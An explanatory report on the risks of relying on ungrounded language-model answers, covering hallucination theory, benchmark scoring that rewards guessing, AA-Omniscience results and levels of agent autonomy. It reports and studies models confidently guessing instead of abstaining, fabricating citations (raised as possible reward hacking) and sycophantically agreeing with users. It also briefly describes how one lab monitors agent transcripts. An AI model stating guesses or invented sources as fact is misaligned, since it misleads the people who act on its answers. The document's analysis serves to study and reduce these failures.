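# Risks of Giving Language Models Authority When Their Answers Are Not Tied to Verified Facts

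## The claim and what it assumes

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a request. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a likelihood to each possible next word, and a chatbot builds its reply from those likelihoods. Recent chatbots also search for pages that match the question, add them to the request and generate an answer from both. Some systems, which developers call agents, can run code, send messages or operate other software.

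These systems are now very widely used. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

People and firms let language models answer questions, draft work and make decisions because it saves time. A common worry is that where nothing ties the models' statements to verified facts, some false statements will affect decisions without anyone noticing. The worry is also that the danger grows as people come to depend on the models, because people who depend on a tool are less able to notice when it fails.

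### The terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, the economist Askitas (2025) uses nested sets to explain why plausibility matters. Only some of all possible strings of text are grammatical, only some of those are coherent, and only some of those are true. Readers notice garbled text at once, but "The capital of France is Berlin" is grammatical and coherent, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. Askitas places the greatest danger in coherent falsehoods, which readers can hardly detect without checking elsewhere.

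Grounding means tying an answer to something outside the model that can confirm or refute it, such as a document, a database, a test or a proof checker. It belongs to the way people use a model as much as to the model itself. Askitas supplies an example from his own desk: he first met Plato's criticism of writing in an exchange with a language model, and then verified the reference before using it. Had he skipped that step, the same correct answer would have been ungrounded. (Whether a program that predicts text can know anything is a separate dispute, and the worry about ungrounded answers does not depend on settling it.)

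Researchers define overreliance in two ways. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes it as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities. The paper also reports a common definition under which a person overrelies whenever they adopt a wrong output. That standard seems too harsh, because someone who follows a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 would be overrelying the one time it is wrong. It is more useful to define overreliance as relying on a model more than its accuracy on the task justifies. Under either definition, overreliance is a behavior, and the paper distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A hurried person may rely on a model without trusting it much.

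A person or organisation is dependent on a model when they can no longer do the work, or check it, as well without it. Someone can overrely on a chatbot once without losing any ability.

### Five links

The worry is really a chain of separate statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

1. Models state falsehoods, often enough to matter on the tasks people give them. This is a question of measured error rates, and the rates that count are those of current models.
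2. Nothing outside the model catches the falsehood. The answer varies by setting. A compiler rejects some faulty code with no human help, but no comparable program can check a statement about a supplier's intentions.
3. People accept the false statement. Experimenters can test this directly by handing people wrong answers and counting how many they follow.
4. The time saved leads people to delegate more. OpenAI has described something like this in its own customers. When it passed one billion active users, CTV News quoted the company as writing: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply."
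5. Skill and shared knowledge then shrink, so people catch fewer of the errors that follow.

The first three links are enough to cause harm. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six fake case citations generated by a model. This could have happened even if the lawyers had not lost any skill. The last two links add the claim that the danger grows.

Some arithmetic helps in judging that assertion. Suppose a model reviews N contracts a year and makes a serious error in a share e of them. An outside check, perhaps software that compares each quotation with the contract, catches a share g of the errors. A lawyer catches a share h of those that remain. The number that get through is

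N × e × (1 − g) × (1 − h).

Suppose a firm sends a language model 100 contracts a year, and the model's error rate is 10%. If an outside check catches half the errors and a lawyer catches 80% of the rest, one error a year gets through. The model then improves, and its error rate falls to 2%. Pleased with it, the firm sends it 1,000 contracts a year. The lawyer, now busier and out of practice, catches only 40% of the errors that the outside check misses, so six get through.

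These numbers are invented, but they show that better models alone do not refute the worry and that a rising count of errors does not establish it. The chance of an uncaught error per contract has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, and 900 more contracts have been reviewed. Even if the lawyer caught nothing, the rate would only return to 1%. However, the formula treats all errors alike. Askitas suggests that the last few percent of a model's errors may cluster in rare, high-stakes cases. If he is right, the total harm could grow even as the error rate falls.

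### Four degrees of authority

"Giving a model authority" can refer to very different arrangements. Suppose a small manufacturer is about to sign a forty-page supply contract that renews for another year unless the buyer gives 90 days' notice, but the model's answer gives the notice period as 30 days.

| Degree of authority | What the model does | What the lawyer does | What becomes of the error |
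|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Flags clauses that deserve attention | Reads the contract and writes the review | She meets the true figure as she reads |
| Drafts | Writes the review | Edits it and puts her name to it | She catches it if she compares the draft with the contract |
| Decides subject to approval | Chooses which terms to accept and prepares the reply | Approves or refuses | She catches it only if she reopens the contract before approving |
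| Acts alone | Accepts the terms, within limits the firm has set | Looks at a log, perhaps | It surfaces when the manufacturer tries to leave |

Researchers have graded automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. The four degrees above condense a newer five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. An operator directs everything, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver consents to specified risky steps, and an observer can only monitor. The collaborator and consultant levels both fall roughly under drafting.

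Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. So a model's growing ability does not determine how much authority it should have, though firms may well behave as if it did.

The table lists what people are supposed to do. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and in the first three rows the lawyer keeps it. Real authority is actual control over the decision. If she approves the reply without opening the contract, the model has real authority over the notice period, whatever the firm's procedures are. Feng and colleagues warn of such meaningless approvals. How often they occur depends largely on the time, money and skill needed to check whether an output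 is right, and economists have a theory of when people lose control for that reason. Giving the model a modest formal role doesn't remove the risk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify agents, associates the risk of over-reliance with the lowest level of autonomy on one widely used scale.

Firms may not know which row they are in, because staff may conceal what they delegate to language models, and employers cannot supervise what is hidden from them. Askitas cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 75% of knowledge workers used language models at work. Of those, 78% brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using them for their most important tasks. The survey is old by the standards of this field.

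Anthropic is unusual in having tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share and how well people oversee the AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the company's results. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and ran none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic also used Claude for part of the measurement. Claude studied how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

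The same report shows how little of the agents' work people review at this volume. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. Its after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These monitors check for risky behaviour and would not detect an incorrect notice period, so the figures do not measure factual checking.

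Products for the lower rows of the table are already on sale. The Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026) reports in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that OpenAI's September launches included agents that a company can configure for accounting, marketing or legal roles, and a "Decisions API" that has a model pick from preset options in a fraction of a second.

### Who makes the claim

Few researchers assert the whole chain of claims together. Sadeddine and colleagues focus on people who ask a chatbot what they once asked a search engine. These users used to open one or more result pages and find the information there. Now the model synthesizes the information for them, and they may act on its answer even when it is false.

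Tanise Pagnan Ceron, a computer scientist at Bocconi University, warns against treating chatbots as sources of truth. She describes a senior professional who asked ChatGPT what a term meant in a particular context and took the answer as settled. A friend of hers planned to use it to calculate a diet for his ageing dog, then compare the answer with those of two other chatbots. Ceron thinks this comparison offers poor protection against errors, because different companies train their models on much the same web pages and the models tend to share mistakes. She seems right that agreement between models is weak evidence, though disagreement would still have been useful to the friend. She adds that a chatbot composes each answer afresh, so no editor or reviewer has seen it.

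Ceron does not want people to stop using chatbots. She rates paraphrase and translation as low-risk and fact retrieval as high-risk, and asks users to check any facts they retrieve against authoritative sources. She bases these ratings on where the information comes from and leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a mistranslated termination clause could do the manufacturer more harm than a dozen wrong dates in a pub quiz.

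Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to describing the full chain. They connect single errors of judgment to a longer pattern in which people rely on the model instead of thinking for themselves, lose skill and motivation, and become less able to tell when to trust the model.

Askitas describes the history of technology as the systematic outsourcing of human faculties to machines. Cooking and grinding moved part of digestion outside the body, so teeth weakened and the gut shortened, and people gained time for other things. Engines replaced muscle, people became less fit, and fitness clubs appeared in response. IBM mainframes replaced NASA's human calculators, while people continued to handle design and oversight. Satellite navigation lets drivers travel confidently through unfamiliar places but may dull their sense of direction. In his account, people stopped practising something each time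 and later had to invent a discipline to make up for it.

Language models extend this series to summarising, composing and arguing. Askitas expects faster intellectual work and, possibly, growing cognitive dependence, and he imagines "fitness clubs for the mind". He thinks this handover differs from earlier ones because the models are fluent, and people take fluency for a sign of understanding even when the text is false. He therefore recommends checks outside the model and a preference for domains where answers are easy to check. His essay offers analogy and conjecture about dependence, with little measurement, and the analogy supports both worry and optimism. Plato feared that writing would erode memory, and Askitas judges him right in the narrow sense but "wrong in the long arc", since writing made modern science and law possible.

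### Why delegating may still be sensible

People have always handed decisions to fallible tools and experts. A manufacturer hires a lawyer because he lacks her expertise, so he usually cannot check her work. She may overlook a clause, as a language model might, but he still benefits if the harm from her errors is smaller than the burden of finding the time and expertise himself. A rule that he may act only on statements he has verified would forbid most dealings with professionals, and probably with his own staff.

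On this view, it is fair to compare the model's help with what would have happened without it. A firm that can't afford a lawyer may otherwise sign a contract without reading all of it. Refusing help also has drawbacks, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists have documented "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations and lose the benefit.

Ibrahim and colleagues nonetheless reject the comparison with ordinary tools. They argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually have minor consequences. Language models are not yet reliably correct across the domains where people use them. This objection weakens in any domain where models become accurate enough, but their other objection would still apply. People use language models for writing, reasoning and judgment,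 and they need these same abilities to evaluate an answer. Someone who lets these abilities decline may therefore be unable to tell in which domains the models are accurate enough.

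## Why language models state falsehoods

Language models state falsehoods in large part because of how developers build them. Pretraining first produces a program that continues text plausibly, and post-training then turns that program into an assistant.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a developer collects an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The program repeats this step across the whole collection, and nobody labels any sentence true or false. Researchers call the result a base model.

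In post-training, developers typically show the base model examples of good dialogue and then adjust it towards answers that human raters or other models prefer. This removes some falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the base model picked up from its training text, but it can also add others. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A manufacturer who says he thinks his notice period is 30 days may therefore get agreement instead of a correction.

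### Why a good predictor of text makes things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They prove that a base model that predicts text well will produce certain kinds of falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true.

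The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Anyone who has a language model can turn it into a judge of statements: accept a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability, and reject it otherwise. If this judge performs badly, the model must also write falsehoods. The theorem uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
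- p is the probability distribution that the training text comes from, which gives no probability to E. p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the probability that the model generates a statement in E.
- err_iiv ("is it valid") is the judge's error rate on a test. Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from p, and half are false ones drawn at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
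- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to the accepted statements and the total that p gives them.

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judge errs if it accepts a false statement. The model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge also errs if it rejects true statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does. At most |V| of them are true, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest goes to false statements.

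To illustrate the theorem, suppose 1,000 people come up equally often in conversation, and the training text gives the birthdays of 800 of them. There are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. A calibrated model puts 80% of its probability on the birthdays it has learned. It spreads the other 20% evenly over the 73,000 possible birthday statements about the remaining 200 people, because a fifth of new text will concern them and nothing in the training text favours any date. Each of these statements gets slightly less than 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 true statements make up a tenth of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 guesses about the unknown birthdays is right.

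A developer can estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training text from the share that appear in it only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the net is about a fifth. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once; their share is used only to estimate how many are missing. The bound is approximate because of correction terms, which come to roughly one percentage point plus δ for birthdays and a billion training examples.

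An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala 2024, first posted in 2023), proved a similar bound for a model that generates text without a prompt and cannot say "I don't know". Its example was posts about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, and when. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstention, and extends the argument to errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and his co-authors cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) as largely corroborating the relationship between single mentions, calibration and hallucination.

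The single-mention bound does not cover some familiar errors. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, as one would expect, because the training text repeats them. But published works also tend to appear several times, on authors' pages and in other papers' references, and models have been notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. A later model spelled the word out before answering and got it right.

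The wrong notice period in the supply contract is another such case. The model has the contract, so the right figure is available. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why models must contradict a document they have been given, since checking answers against the document could filter out those errors.

### Why falsehoods survive post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the 200 missing birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use discourage this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being correct earns c points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Students also guess on exams, but they learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing.

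"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that may contain hallucinations.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower on accuracy because it declined to answer so many questions.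 When the questions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Training on human preferences may also lead models to state falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their preferences learn the same bias.

All this shows what the tests reward, but there is less evidence on whether the rewards cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models at successive stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking post-trained models for citations raised the rate sharply,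 and by more than asking for a longer answer did.

These figures seem to conflict with the idea that post-training mainly removes falsehoods, though the post-trained models also cited more and so had more chances to fabricate sources. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but that did not happen. He concludes that reward-seeking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, since the models may be following the instruction to supply sources. Determining the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The models he tested were fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading systems.

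### Marking that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain. If the chance is 90%, the expected score is 0.6 and the model should answer. Setting t to zero removes the penalty, which gives ordinary marking.

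Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. The newer idea is to tell the model the penalty within mainstream benchmarks, instead of adding another specialised test for hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. If the instructions don't state the penalty, a cautious model may be best for some users and one that guesses more readily may be best for others.

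For the *Nature* version, the team tried this on four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Ordinary marking, no rule stated | Stated penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
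| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models. It raised their scores when the penalty was stated but lowered them under ordinary marking, so a developer who chose by headline accuracy would have rejected it.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. The team also acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold.

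### Are the models "untethered"?

One argument that language models are untethered from the facts is based on how they produce text. Askitas compares them with the autoregressive models that economists use to forecast a series from its own past values. No such model of Volkswagen's share price could have predicted the crash of September 2015, because the company's cheating on emissions tests had not affected earlier prices. Similarly, a language model can't reliably supply a fact that was not in its training text.

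Askitas also discusses the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for models that mimic fluent language without understanding it. Critics of the phrase point out that models often produce sentences that are not in their training data. Askitas replies that a fitted forecasting model also produces values that are not in its data, but these values lie close to the fitted line.

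Kalai and colleagues reject word-by-word prediction as the explanation for hallucination. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and nobody thinks this makes them hallucinate. The probability of a whole document equals the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training a model to predict each next word therefore has the same statistical target as training it to match whole documents, and the theorem holds for any model fitted to that target. The *Nature* version names "next-word pretraining" as the source of the pressure, but the inequality is the same.

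There are exceptions. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that limits on computation may lead a model to begin a sentence that it cannot truthfully finish. A very crude predictor can fail for a similar reason. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong. These errors come from the two-word limit, and current models can use far more text.

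The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. In both the missing birthday and the hidden emissions scandal, the data don't contain the answer. Askitas also reaches much the same view of rare facts through a different argument. A model can learn grammar from samples because it recurs in every sentence, but nobody can work out Marie Curie's birthplace from other people's birthplaces. Kalai and colleagues seem right that the problem comes from the goal of matching text, regardless of the order in which a model produces the words.

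On this view, whether language models understand text or only parrot it matters little to why they state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. A model with more understanding still could not work out a birthday it had no evidence about. It might recognise that it lacked the evidence, but if it were trained purely to predict text, it would still fill in a date, because text about birthdays contains dates.

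Pretraining ties a model to its training text, and through that text to whatever facts it repeats, so "untethered" is too strong. The tie is weaker for a detail from a single obituary than for often-repeated facts such as capital cities and Einstein's birthday. A model that abstains wherever the tie is weak avoids the errors the theorem describes, regardless of how it generates text. Askitas himself recommends "robust abstention".

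### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem does not show that deployed systems must hallucinate. It applies to any model, but it implies errors only if δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small, but post-training can increase it. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system would predict text very badly, so its δ would be large, but it doesn't need to predict text well. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

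The trivial system's drawback is that it can answer very little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. For those questions, a model can only abstain or make up an answer. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions on SimpleQA, and a firm that wanted answers might well prefer a model that declined fewer.

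Other researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) repeats an argument from the theory of computation that no model with finitely many parameters can match every computable function, so its output will be wrong on some inputs. This rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that declines the questions it can't answer. Suzuki and colleagues, cited in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), hold that hallucinations are inevitable but "can be made statistically negligible".

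*Innovation* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's framework and concludes that "innovation and hallucination are two sides of the same coin". Innovation here roughly means going beyond the training text. A model that only recited true training text would make no errors, but few people would find it very useful.

Guo and Li (2026) raise a harder objection in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They treat memorising arbitrary facts as storing a long list in too little memory. Engineers can store such a list compactly with a Bloom filter, which recognises every item on the list but sometimes accepts items that aren't on it. Guo and Li prove that a model short of memory faces a similar trade-off. Even with perfect data and optimal training, its most efficient strategy is to give some falsehoods high confidence rather than forget or abstain.

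If this describes real models, a confidence threshold will miss some errors. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a false birthday will state it whether the threshold t is 0.75 or 0.9. Guo and Li found the pattern in experiments on synthetic and real data, but their theorem concerns an idealised model working from memory. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that consulting a database of facts could help, even if the database were built entirely from the training text.

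### What has changed since the proposal

Developers have taken up parts of the proposal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. Guessing is then worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a threshold that Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than the usual zero, though not right for every use. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no numbers to these outcomes. Researchers are also training models to abstain, and *I-CALM* (2026) lists several methods for doing so, some of which use rewards.

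Established benchmarks have been slower to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which it describes as the four that dominate leaderboards, still give no credit for declining to answer. But all four date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the tests developers now compete on.

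## How often current models are wrong, and whether they admit it

The theorem about birthdays gives a minimum error rate for a model that always fills in a date. The error rate of today's models must be measured, and it depends heavily on which questions a tester asks and whether the model may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests models on difficult factual questions. The models get no documents, search or other tools, so they must answer from memory or say they don't know. The leading model now gets about four-fifths of the questions right. The top models differ enormously in how they handle the questions they can't answer.

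### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of the benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program narrowed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

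The team wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the county that contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

The model is instructed to say clearly when it doesn't know an answer, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

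A second model then grades each response. For example, the right heating value for coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so the grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. The grading is sometimes strict, so a model that gives a software version as "1.5" when the answer key has "1.5.0" gets the same mark as one that invents a number.

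Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from these marks:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and abstentions.

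The net score is equivalent to the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the penalty set at 1 point per error. A model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round, though no model came close to declining every question.

### A hallucination rate is not an error rate

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. The article mistakenly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Both figures can't be shares of the same answers, because they add up to 142%.

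Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, even though it had the highest accuracy of any model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest* correctly explains that the model almost never declined a question it couldn't answer.

Even Vice's description, that the model makes up an answer when it "doesn't know", slightly overstates what the measure shows. The grader only marks an answer as wrong, and can't distinguish a blind guess from the kind of confident falsehood that Guo and Li predict.

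A model that always declines to answer has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't make a model useful. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models tend to know less, so it probably declined to answer nearly every question.

The hallucination rate can also rise sharply when errors barely do. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Accuracy also rose by 1.8 points, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score stayed at about 43.

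### Two models with the same net score

Each wrong answer cancels one correct answer in the net score, so very different models can get the same score. Fable 5.1 got about 67% of the questions right and 24% wrong, gave partial answers to about 2%, and declined 6.6%.

A much more cautious model that had a hallucination rate of 4% could match Fable 5.1's net score with an accuracy of only 45.6%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Imagined cautious model |
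|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 45.6% |
| Incorrect | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| Declined or partially correct | 9.0% | 52.2% |
| Net score (an error costs 1 point) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Score if an error costs half a point | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −4.2 | 39.0 |

Someone who doesn't check answers should prefer the cautious model. If the manufacturer copied answers straight into his tenders, he would include about 24 false statements for every 100 questions he asked Fable 5.1, and about 2 for every 100 he asked the cautious model. With the cautious model, he would have to look elsewhere for answers to roughly half of his questions, but he would know which ones.

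Someone who checks every answer may well prefer Fable 5.1, which gives about 22 more correct answers per 100 questions. She loses only the time she spends finding its errors. How much she gains depends on the question. A lawyer given the name of a case can check within minutes whether it concerns remoteness of damage, but might need an hour to find the case without the name. To check which county the Arkansas farm is in, however, she has to look up the county, which she could have done without the model.

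She would also have to catch about 91% of Fable 5.1's errors to end up with as few as the cautious model makes unaided. The lawyer in the earlier contract example caught 80% at her best.

A penalty of 1 therefore suits neither user very well. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct half a point per error, which would favour Fable 5.1. A half-point penalty seems reasonable for a researcher collecting leads, but for a pharmacist looking up a maximum dose, even a 3-point penalty may be too small.

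### What has changed in a year

In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, after answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Only two other models, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4, scored above zero. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly (39%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it was wrong on about half of all questions. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly through higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

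Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. When it does not give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one roughly 57% of the time, which is its hallucination rate.

The two sets of scores come from different questions. For version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new version, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain the rise. Most of the improvement also appeared on the original questions,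 where the best score was 4.8 in November 2025 and Fable 5.1 scored about 43 in September 2026.

The Fable scores don't measure one model's memory alone, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to a different Claude model and Artificial Analysis leaves this mechanism switched on. When it tested Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded such a handover in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions. The scores therefore describe the product that customers use, which is probably what a customer wants to know.

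Google's models have changed even more in how often they decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had hallucination rates of 88% and 91%. Two of their successors, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates on the current leaderboard, at about 4%. New questions are very unlikely to explain a fall that large. Whatever their accuracy, the two newer models are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions.

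This is the best evidence so far that developers can reduce frequent guessing. Google seems to have done so within a year, at least when the instructions invite the model to answer "I don't know."

Argon's caution probably lowers its accuracy. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best on the leaderboard, and with a 4% hallucination rate this limits its accuracy to about 66%. Fable 5.2 is at least 13 points more accurate. Some of the gap is presumably due to differences in knowledge, but some may come from lucky guesses that Argon doesn't make, like those that raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA.

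Developers also have more reason to accept that tradeoff than they did a year ago. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of each model's score on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. The weights aren't perfect, since a model that declined every question would get all 5 points for avoiding hallucination.

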